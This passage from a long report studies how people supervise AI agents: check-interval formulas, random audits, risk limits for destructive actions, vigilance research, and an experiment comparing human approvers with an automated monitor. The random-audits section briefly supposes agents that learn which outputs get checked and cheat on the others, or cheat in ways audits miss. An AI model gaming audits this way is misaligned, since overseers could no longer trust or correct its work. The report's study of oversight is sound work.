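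Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. Under a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed at a one-hour task two times in a row as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the two short successes are more likely than the one long success, the hazard rises within the task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. Among the strongest models, runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard in all five that Zhao could test in METR's older data release and in three of five in the newer one. This finding is fragile, because when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten strongest models in the newer release gave a clear result.

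The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao found this to be false in a simple experiment. The AI model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic with a known answer at every step. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, the error rate returned to about the level of a short chain.

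Arithmetic chains are very different from agent work, but a supervisor who measures errors on short runs may still underestimate the error rate on long ones. Verifying an intermediate result may return the agent's error rate to its level at the start of the run. A constant hazard rate λ remains a reasonable assumption for deciding how often to check, provided the supervisor estimates λ from runs of the planned length.

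### The best interval between checks

Suppose a check costs c, errors occur at rate λ per hour, and each hour the agent spends building on an error costs L. A supervisor who checks every τ hours pays c/τ per hour for the checks. An error is equally likely to occur at any point between two checks, so on average the agent builds on it for τ/2 hours before she finds it, which costs λLτ/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is

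c/τ + λLτ/2

A longer interval makes the checks cheaper and the errors more expensive. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, at

τ* = √(2c/(λL))

Suppose a check takes six minutes, the system makes one error every ten hours, and each hour built on an error loses one hour of the reviewer's wage. In hours of her time, c = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and L = 1. The best interval is √2, or about 1.4 hours, and the attention share is 0.1/1.4, or about 7%. If a better model makes a quarter as many errors, the interval doubles to 2.8 hours and the share halves to 3.5%. The share is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so the error rate must fall a hundredfold to cut the share to a tenth. But if each hour built on an error costs 100 times the wage, she should check every eight and a half minutes and spend 71% of the running time on it.

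The formula doesn't include run length, so with a constant error rate the best share of attention is the same for a ten-hour run as for a thousand-hour run, and total attention grows in proportion to run length. A better model lowers the share, but the growth is still proportional. Total attention grows more slowly than run length only if the error rate falls during the run. If the error rate follows a Weibull hazard curve with shape parameter k, total attention grows as T^((1+k)/2), where T is the run length. A run ten times as long then needs 6.3 times the attention if k is 0.6, and 32 times if k is 2. If each check gives the agent a fresh start, the error rate depends only on the time since the last check, and the best share is constant again.

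Operators of large computers use the same rule, the Young–Daly formula, to decide how often a program should save its state in case the machine crashes. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted it to AI agents in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. In their version, an agent that fails a check discards all its work since the previous check, including good work done before the error. The loss is then τ instead of τ/2, so the best interval is shorter by a factor of √2, or one hour in the example.

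The researchers tested the rule with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic, where the model got about 5% of steps wrong. An error-free program checked the work, and they counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they compared, the ones that used the fewest calls in total, counting checks, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. A sixteenfold increase in the calls counted per check therefore led to a fourfold increase in the interval. This confirms the rule's arithmetic more than it validates the rule for human reviewers, who miss things and take longer on some checks than on others.

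In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight participants supervise real agents. Participants who noticed a bad result usually went back to the beginning, read forward to the first wrong step, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest. The researchers then built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time for all of this. In an experiment with 48 participants and simulated agents, checking at the chosen points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. Completion time includes waiting for the agent, so the saving in human attention may have been larger or smaller.

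### When longer output takes longer to check

The formula so far assumes that each check takes a fixed time c. If the supervisor instead reads everything the agent has produced since the last check, each check takes c + rτ, where r is the reading time per hour of output. The share of her attention the agent takes up becomes c/τ + r. The best interval stays the same, because she reads the same total however often she checks. But the share can't fall below r, even if the agent's error rate falls.

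The table uses the six-minute check from before and an invented reading time of three minutes per hour of output.

| Errors | Best interval | Share, fixed check only | Share, with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 hours | 1.4 hours | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| One per 40 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| One per 1,000 hours | 14 hours | 0.7% | 5.7% |

The agent in the bottom row is a hundred times as reliable as the one in the top row, but the supervisor still spends almost half as much time supervising it. To get below 5%, she has to read less of the output or find a quicker way to check it. The fixed time each check takes, such as opening the work and remembering what it was for, is also the only reason to let output accumulate. Without it, Zhao and colleagues point out, the best policy is to check after every step.

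Review time rises much faster if every check means rereading the whole draft rather than only the new output. With hourly checks at three minutes per hour of accumulated output, a ten-hour run takes 165 minutes of reading instead of 30, and a hundred-hour run takes about 250 hours instead of five. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, proved that when review time rises this way and the number of checks is fixed, the gaps between checks should never shrink as the work goes on. Early checks are quick and correct misunderstandings before the agent builds on them.

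Their experiments partly support this. An AI agent built web pages in ten stages, and another AI model, standing in for a human reviewer, reviewed each page three times. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 averaged 7.7 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.6 for pages reviewed after stages 7, 8 and 9. The later reviews also required more than twice as much reading. But pages reviewed after stages 1, 4 and 9, a schedule that also has widening gaps, averaged 7.0, below the 7.6 for nearly even spacing at 2, 5 and 8. With only ten pages and no human reviewers, the results support early review better than they support any exact schedule.

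### When to stop checking

The interval formula assumes that a check always finds the error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, instead treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn anything up. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability p, the reviewer needs m minutes on average to find an error that is there, and an error that gets past her costs D minutes more than one she catches. The best checking time is

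m × ln(pD/m)

if pD is greater than m, and zero otherwise. With m = 5 and D = 590, checking pays only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. At an error rate of 10% the reviewer should spend 12 minutes on each draft, and at 1% less than one minute.

As long as checking is worth the reviewer's time, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, however good the model is. When the model improves, the reviewer should spend less time checking, until the error rate is back at 0.85%. A better model lowers that rate only once it is good enough to use unchecked. But if tests or source links halve the time it takes to find an error, the rate also falls by about half.

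A reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas under the formula the amount of checking should change gradually. Human reviewers may behave differently.

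A reviewer needs evidence that errors are rare before they can safely stop checking drafts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some small value x, they need to audit about 3/x drafts of the same kind and find no errors. When x is 0.85%, that is about 352 drafts.

### A limit for severe harm

All these rules weigh time against the cost of errors, which makes sense only if the company can tolerate the errors. For an error like wiping the customer database, the company may prefer to set a limit δ on the probability that it happens even once during T hours of operation.

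Let μ be the rate at which the agent attempts such an action. A reviewer with coverage q and detection rate d stops a fraction qd of the attempts, so the rest get through at a rate of μ(1 − qd) per hour. For small risks, the chance of harm over the run is about μT(1 − qd). Keeping this below δ requires

q ≥ (1 − δ/(μT))/d

Coverage can't exceed 100%, so no amount of it is enough once T exceeds δ/(μ(1 − d)).

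Suppose the agent attempts one such action per 10,000 hours and the company accepts a 1% risk. Without review, it can run the agent for 100 hours. The table gives the coverage the company needs for longer runs at two detection rates. The lower rate, 13.6%, comes from an experiment on people supervising AI agents, which a later section describes.

| Hours of operation | Coverage needed, d = 0.95 | Coverage needed, d = 0.136 |
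|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none |
| 110 | 10% | 67% |
| 200 | 53% | not possible |
| 1,000 | 95% | not possible |
| 2,000 | 100% | not possible |

A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful actions extends the limit from 100 hours to 2,000. One who catches 13.6% extends it to about 116 hours, even if she examines everything. The hours add up across agents, so a company with 100 agents would reach the limit after 20 hours with the better reviewer and after about 70 minutes with the worse one.

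The review required under such a limit also grows linearly, not sublinearly, after the first 100 hours of operation. The output to examine is qT = (T − 100)/d hours. With d = 0.95, each additional hour of operation adds about 1.05 hours of output to examine, until coverage reaches 100%.

Adding reviewers helps if they miss different things. Two independent reviewers who each catch 95% would together catch 99.75% and raise the limit to 40,000 hours. Matching one 95% reviewer would take 21 independent reviewers who each catch 13.6%. But reviewers with the same training and the same screen are unlikely to be independent. A safer agent helps more predictably, because a tenfold fall in μ makes the limit ten times as long at any detection rate.

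### How many agents one person can supervise

Economists have a model for work in which most problems are routine and a few need an expert. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) showed that when it is hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it, production workers should learn to handle the common problems and pass the exceptions to specialists. The specialists' time limits such a hierarchy, because an expert can use the same knowledge repeatedly but only during the hours she works (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*).

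The span of control is the number of workers one manager can serve. In the standard model, as *The Turing Valley* (2024) describes it, an expert who needs a fraction c of a working period for each referral can handle 1/c referrals in that period. If each agent asks f questions per hour and each answer takes h hours, the expert's span is 1/(fh) agents. The agent in the payment job asks one question an hour, and each answer takes five minutes. That is an attention share of 8.3%, so one engineer could serve 12 such agents. When reading is included, the share in the table is 12.1% and the span is eight.

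Twelve agents is a ceiling because it leaves her no spare time, and a queue forms whenever several questions come at once. If questions arrive at random and the time per answer varies widely, the average wait under standard queueing theory is 15 minutes with nine agents and 55 minutes with eleven. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, since an agent doesn't ask more questions while it waits, but the agents would still spend much of their time idle.

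Better agents don't necessarily widen the span of control, because they ask fewer questions but the remaining ones are harder and may take longer to answer. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that as AI takes over more of workers' tasks, the best span can first fall and then rise. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, assume that computing power is plentiful relative to human time. In their model, AI agents with the knowledge of ordinary workers push people from routine work into handling exceptions, and the most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their expertise to much more work.

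These models assume that workers know when a problem is beyond them. AI agents don't always detect this, so a span of control calculated only from the questions they ask leaves out the time a supervisor needs to inspect their work.

Robotics has a similar measure, fan-out, which is the number of robots one operator can run at once. It equals

neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the robot she is attending to. With 55 minutes of neglect time and five minutes of interaction, fan-out is 12, the same as the span of control in the payment example. If she also needs three minutes to remember what each robot was doing, fan-out falls to about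 eight. For an AI agent, the best checking interval can serve as the neglect time. An interval of 1.4 hours and a six-minute check give a fan-out of 15, as long as no two agents need the operator at the same time.

### Random audits

A worker who learns a regular schedule of checks can exploit it. An employee who knows that the auditor reads every tenth invoice can cheat on the other nine. An AI agent might learn during training which of its outputs get checked, and an attacker who has taken control of an agent might work this out too. Choosing the checks at random prevents this.

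Random audits can also deter cheating. Suppose cheating brings a gain g and detection brings a penalty P. If an auditor examines a random fraction q of the work and detects a fraction d of the cheating in it, cheating isn't worthwhile when qdP is greater than g. With a penalty 20 times the gain, just over 5% coverage is enough at a detection rate of 95%, and 37% coverage is enough at a detection rate of 13.6%. A heavier penalty can therefore replace much of the checking.

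This argument carries over to AI agents only if they respond to the penalty. A developer can lower the score of a training run that fails an audit, and the agent may learn not to cheat, or to cheat in ways the audit misses. Once the developer has released the agent and stopped updating it, it doesn't learn from a failed audit, though people can still use the result to correct or withdraw the agent.

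Random audits are much more likely to catch an agent that cheats repeatedly than one that does its damage in a single action. If an auditor checks a random 10% of actions and detects 95% of the violations among them, it has an 86% chance of catching an agent that cheats 20 times, but less than a 10% chance of catching one that cheats once.

The sample for random audits doesn't have to grow with the run, so the attention needed per task stays fixed, which is the most favourable growth pattern. The 352 clean audits that put an error rate below 0.85% support the same limit for a million outputs as for ten thousand, provided the auditor picks them at random from all of the work. But a rate just under 0.85% in a million outputs still means about 8,500 errors. If the auditor notices only 13.6% of the errors in the outputs she checks, the same 352 clean results are consistent with an error rate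 of 6%.

### Verification as the scarce input

Checking time limits how much an organisation can gain from faster agents. If the payment job takes a person 16 hours, and supervising an agent on it takes 20 minutes of answering questions and an hour of review, the agent cuts human time by at most a factor of 12, even if it finishes instantly. Lijo applies this reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but the GDPval paper put the speedup from GPT-5 at between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures. Lijo calculates that with the same review time, even a perfect, instant model would have made the work only 3.6 times faster.

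*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole economy. In its model, growing computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Competition then pushes companies to use unverified work, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the damage. Under the interval formula, for example, a company that bears only a quarter of the cost of its agents' errors will check half as often as it should.

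Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation reduces the supply of people who can check. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, and agents now do much of that work. Using AI to verify AI would ease the shortage, but the verifier may miss the same errors as the agent. These predictions come from a theoretical model and depend on verification staying expensive. That is less true in mathematics, where a program can check a suitably formatted proof in seconds.

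### Where to spend the checks

Checking everything equally often needs no judgment about which work is dangerous, but it is inefficient when the stakes vary. Suppose the shop's agent spends 90% of its time on product descriptions, where an hour built on an error costs one hour's wage, and 10% on refund rules, where it costs 100 hours' wages. With the same six-minute checks and one error per ten hours, the best single interval for all the work is 26 minutes, which gives an attention share of 23%. If the supervisor checks descriptions every 85 minutes and refund rules every eight and a half, the share falls to 13% and the losses from errors fall by the same proportion. The number of checks per hour should rise with the square root of the stakes, so work that is 100 times as costly to get wrong needs ten times as many checks.

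Checking by uncertainty directs the supervisor to the work most likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues' model gives each step its own chance of success. In one five-step plan, the agent's first two actions succeed 70% of the time and the last three 85% to 90%. Once step 1 is done, the best places to check are after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the supervisor can skip the check after step 4, one of the more reliable steps.

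The benefit depends on how well the warning signs match the errors. If an automated monitor flags 20% of the outputs and these contain 70% of the errors, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors she reads will stop 56% of all errors by reading the flagged outputs. Reading a random 20% would stop 16%. But she never sees the 30% of errors that the monitor missed, and she can't tell whether that share is really 30% or 60% unless she also samples outputs that the monitor passed. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm in the previous section combines its rule for unfamiliar inputs with random spot checks for a similar reason.

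Any check on an irreversible action has to happen before the action is taken. The interval formula does not apply, because it assumes that the loss grows with the time an error goes unnoticed, whereas an irreversible action causes the whole loss at once. The supervisor therefore has to decide separately whether to check each such action. A check is worth its cost, c, if p × d × D is greater than c, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the detection rate and D is the damage.

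Suppose an agent is about to delete old order records, with a 0.1% chance that it has picked the wrong ones, and that deleting the wrong ones would do damage equal to 200 hours of work. If the supervisor catches 95% of such mistakes, a check is worth up to 11 minutes of their time. If they catch only 13.6%, it is worth about a minute and a half. An email to one customer is just as irreversible, but if it has a 1% chance of being wrong and a mistake takes an hour to put right, even a reviewer who catches 95% of mistakes shouldn't spend more than 34 seconds on it.

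## Laboratory experiments on people watching automated systems

The models in the previous section treated a reviewer's detection rate as fixed. In experiments, it varies with how long she has been watching, what else she has to do and how often anything goes wrong. This research began in the Second World War, after British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines missed more of the signals on their screens as a patrol went on.

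### The clock test

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

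According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, people's accuracy at detecting signals in a two-hour experiment fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more gradually until the end. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decrement was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. An engineer who watches an agent for four hours would therefore spend most of that time with reduced accuracy, but she probably wouldn't get much worse after the initial decline.

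A watcher can miss more signals because she has become worse at telling them from the background, or because she wants stronger evidence before she reports one. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of signals she reports, F is the share of harmless events she wrongly reports, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose H is 80% and F is 10% at the start, and an hour later they have fallen to 60% and 3%. Her sensitivity is 2.1 both times, so she can still recognise a signal as well as before. Her criterion has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, which means she has become more reluctant to report one.

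*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of disagreement over whether watchers become less sensitive to signals over time or more cautious about reporting them. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 42 studies and 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71, where 1 is one standard deviation of the unexplained variation in scores. Critics reply that many such falls may be artefacts. Watchers in easy tasks make almost no false alarms, so when they become more cautious, only their hits can fall, and their calculated sensitivity drops even if their real sensitivity hasn't changed.

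The critics tested this by asking people to pick out four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, the stream also included animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms than ordinary objects did. When the researchers compared responses to the targets and to these near misses, they found that people's criterion had become stricter but their sensitivity had not fallen. Skinner, Cook and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a continuous task in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026). Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it goes too far to rule out real losses in every kind of watching.

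### Why watchers get worse

The main explanations of the decline make different predictions about longer runs.

Resource theories hold that watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it recovers. If so, performance should be worse on longer or harder watches and improve with rest. Some evidence fits this. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants had to withhold a routine keypress whenever a particular stimulus appeared. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks when the task was demanding and stayed at about 65% when it was easy. But these theories also have to explain why the decline usually levels off after half an hour, since performance should keep falling if the capacity keeps draining.

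Other psychologists think that watching is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so the mind wanders. If so, attention should lapse most during long, uneventful runs, and anything that makes the job more interesting should help, even without a rest. In one version of the clock test, a telephone message after an hour encouraged participants to try harder, and their performance improved sharply. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance.

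A compromise between these views is that people keep their mental capacity but gradually lose control over what they focus it on. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this on nearly 600 people. Loss of control accompanied the drop in detections but explained only a small part of it.

If the watcher has instead become stricter about what she reports, it may be because she has learned that signals are rarer than she expected. People tend to begin a session expecting more signals than they get, and then report less often until their reports match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this idea. The idea implies that a very long run should be no worse than a moderately long one, because reports stop falling once they match the true rate. But a more reliable system should lead to more missed signals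 in a run of any length, because its watcher learns to expect almost none.

Klein and Feltmate expect several of these causes to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task. For a supervisor of AI agents, the learned expectation that errors are rare is the hardest of them to deal with, because errors will still be rare after a rest.

### Automation that almost always works

People who supervise automation usually have other work to do at the same time. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simulated flight task. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block included sixteen gauge faults. The software corrected most of them, and the participants had ten seconds to catch any it missed.

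For some participants, the software corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, the share alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, participants with alternating reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while detection under constant reliability stayed low. The difference was statistically significant in every block after the first. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped correcting faults altogether. Participants used to constant reliability then improved, but they still detected fewer faults than the others.

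Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the gap to complacency, an uncritical reliance on automation that leads people to stop checking it. The participants may instead have made a sensible choice, since they had two other jobs and the experimenters had told them to concentrate on those. But sensible people would watch software that misses 44% of faults more closely than software that misses 12.5%, and the experiment found no significant difference between the two constant levels. With only 24 people across four arrangements, it could easily have failed to detect one.

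*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports results for 40 people, whose detection of automation failures became substantially worse after about 20 minutes when the automation's reliability was constant. The paper also reports that people whose only task was to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So people miss failures when they trust a steady machine and also have something else to attend to. An engineer running a dozen agents always has something else to attend to, which makes the spans of control in the previous section look optimistic.

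### Rare errors

Better agents make fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of errors when there are fewer of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes how Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated X-ray images of baggage. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, searchers went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show this low-prevalence effect.

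This effect differs from the vigilance decrement in how long the signal lasts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in a vigilance experiment are usually brief, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on. The effect could therefore weaken later review as well as live watching, even when the reviewer is fresh and has unlimited time.

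Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 outputs from an agent and her miss rates match Wolfe's. If half of the outputs contain an error, she misses 7% of 500, or 35. If a better agent makes errors in only 1% of its outputs, she misses 30% of ten, or three. The better agent makes a fiftieth as many errors, but she misses about a twelfth as many. She is still much better off with the better agent, but she catches only 70% of its errors. Anyone who assumed she would still catch 93% would expect her to miss less than one error instead of three.

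*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift in their criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

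The shift was also larger, by about one standard deviation, when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Searchers who are told again and again that there was nothing to find probably stop expecting targets. Reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that many laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. In some related tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to count borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare.

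### Taking back control

A supervisor who notices a failure may also have to take over, and simulator studies of automated driving measure how long this takes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers that took an average of 2.7 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.7 seconds and 660 metres in 19.8 seconds.

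These figures mix drivers of different ages, doing different things, in situations of varying urgency, so they can't show whether a driver reacts more slowly after two hours of automation than after ten minutes, which is the most important comparison for long runs. Researchers who allow for deep disengagement give drivers more time. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, where the seat reclined and some drivers had permission to sleep, drivers had 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped by itself.

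Drivers who react quickly also don't always respond well. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a simulator experiment with 30 people, in which drivers took 3.1 seconds on average to react. The gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration didn't significantly affect reaction time, but they did affect how long drivers needed to get their own car under control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* mentions a study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

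### Bainbridge's argument about skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why takeovers go badly, long before anyone tested them in automated cars. She considered chemical plants and similar operations where a computer does the routine control and a person handles whatever the designers couldn't automate. That person needs to be unusually skilled, because they take over only when something has gone wrong. But automation takes away the practice that would maintain their skill.

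Physical skills deteriorate without use. People find knowledge harder to recall when they rarely need it, and they learn it properly only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. Catalini and colleagues later raised the same concern about junior staff, as described in the previous section.

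A supervisor also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. Someone who has to act quickly after hours of automatic operation must decide with very little information.

Her paper supports its argument with examples rather than an experiment, and one early test found no such harm. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants work manually for ten minutes, hand one task to the software for ten, and then take it back. Over four rounds, their manual performance showed no lasting decline. But ten minutes is far too short for anyone to forget a skill, so the experiment didn't test what happens over months.

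Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. The attention share does not include this practice time. An engineer who practises for an hour a week spends about four hours practising per takeover if she has to take over once a month, and 52 hours if a better agent reduces takeovers to once a year.

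### Tasks with little or no decline

Many monitoring tasks are less tiring than Mackworth's clock. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between six and 36 sources at once. Their performance fell slightly or not at all over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. Jerison had people watch three displays and found a steep decline that began with the first signal, so complexity alone doesn't prevent a decline. Training may explain some of the difference. In a study by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a task over several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decline.

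Klein and Feltmate report the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detections don't decline when the signal stays visible. Many of an agent's mistakes do stay visible, since a faulty edit remains in the file. But a command that deletes a database appears only briefly in an approval prompt, and its effects become visible too late to prevent them. The vigilance results therefore apply better to live approval of irreversible actions than to reviewing finished work, where the low-prevalence effect is the greater concern.

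### Breaks and rotation

Rest restored performance fully in some experiments but not in others. In the clock test, performance recovered completely after the half-hour break. Two people who alternated every half hour would each follow that schedule, so the result also supports rotation, though Mackworth tested only one break, not a full day of them. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* used a 40-minute watch with a break after the first 30 minutes, and sensitivity after the break was still below its level in the first ten minutes.

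Short breaks may be enough to limit the decline. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which 30 seconds off every five minutes markedly reduced it. Such breaks take up roughly a tenth of the watching time, and unlike a radar operator watching for submarines, a supervisor can pause an AI agent while she rests.

Feedback can also help during a session. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, participants worked for 18 minutes. Their sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes without feedback, and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Caruso and colleagues' finding, because these participants received occasional feedback rather than confirmation after every item.

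### Planted failures

The low-prevalence effect has proved harder to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Other researchers showed searchers which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at, but that didn't help.

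The effect disappeared when searchers had to pick the item that most resembled a target. They often picked the real one, even when targets were rare. But the effect returned when searchers in a later experiment also had to say whether the item they picked was a target. Asking a reviewer to pick the most suspicious action in a log might help her find the right one, but she would still have to decide whether to stop it.

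Airports in many countries already use software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener that a weapon was fake as soon as she spots it. The software is used mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, and in the US a screener whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting fake targets also helps people find real ones.

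In one experiment, 32 people searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Mixing 50 displays with planted targets into 150 real displays raised the detection rate for real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, which cut misses by about a quarter, without a significant change in false alarms. It also gave participants a third more displays to examine. A second reviewer would double the work but might catch more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no improvement over having two people read every scan.

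The benefit was also mostly limited to targets that were planted often. In an experiment with 160 people, detection improved by 0.8 standard deviations for a target that appeared in every planted display, by about 0.25 for one that appeared in a fifth of them, and not at all for one that never appeared in them. Eye tracking in the smaller experiment showed that searchers looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often, which may explain the difference. A company that plants deletion commands in its agents' logs might therefore make reviewers better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password.

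Bainbridge warned against a cruder version of this idea, making the automation itself fail more often to keep the operator alert. She expected operators to stop trusting such a system. Planted failures avoid this problem if the reviewer learns immediately after each one that it was a test.

### Longer watches or more watchers

Suppose a watcher catches 90% of harmful actions in the first half hour of a session and 80% after that, which is close to the decline Mackworth found. Suppose also that a half-hour break brings her back to 90%. The table compares four ways of watching an agent for eight hours. The rows with two people watching at once assume that they miss different things.

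| Arrangement | Person-hours of watching | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One person throughout | 8 | 19.4% |
| Two people, alternating every half hour | 8 | 10% |
| Two people watching together throughout | 16 | 3.8% |
| Two pairs, alternating every half hour | 16 | 1% |

Having two people alternate half-hour shifts halves or nearly halves the misses without adding any watching time, provided the second person has other useful work between shifts. In the earlier example, where the agent attempts one disastrous action per 10,000 hours and the company accepts a 1% risk, alternating extends the permitted operating time from about 516 hours to 1,000. An extra half hour of watching therefore gives more protection when a fresh person does it than when someone already on duty continues. The attention required still grows in step with the length of the run, because live watching takes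 a minute for every minute the agent operates.

The rarity of failures may be a bigger problem than the decline in detection over time. Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, and the more reliable software in the flight experiment left 12 faults an hour for people to catch. Few of the low-prevalence experiments used targets rarer than 1%. Someone who watched for 2,000 hours a year would see one disastrous action every five years if they happened once per 10,000 hours, which is too rarely to measure her detection rate from real cases. If the company planted one failure a week to keep her alert, she would see about 250 fake failures for every real one, and the fakes would help her only if they looked like the real one.

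## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

People supervising an AI agent have to judge commands, code and written answers, which takes more thought than noticing when a clock pointer skips. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well people do this, both when an agent asks permission to act and when it hands over finished work.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The largest of these experiments appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated monitor would replace the user as the default judge of each action. Anthropic wanted to know whether the monitor was at least as safe as a typical user answering prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway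 through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the monitor allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

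| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
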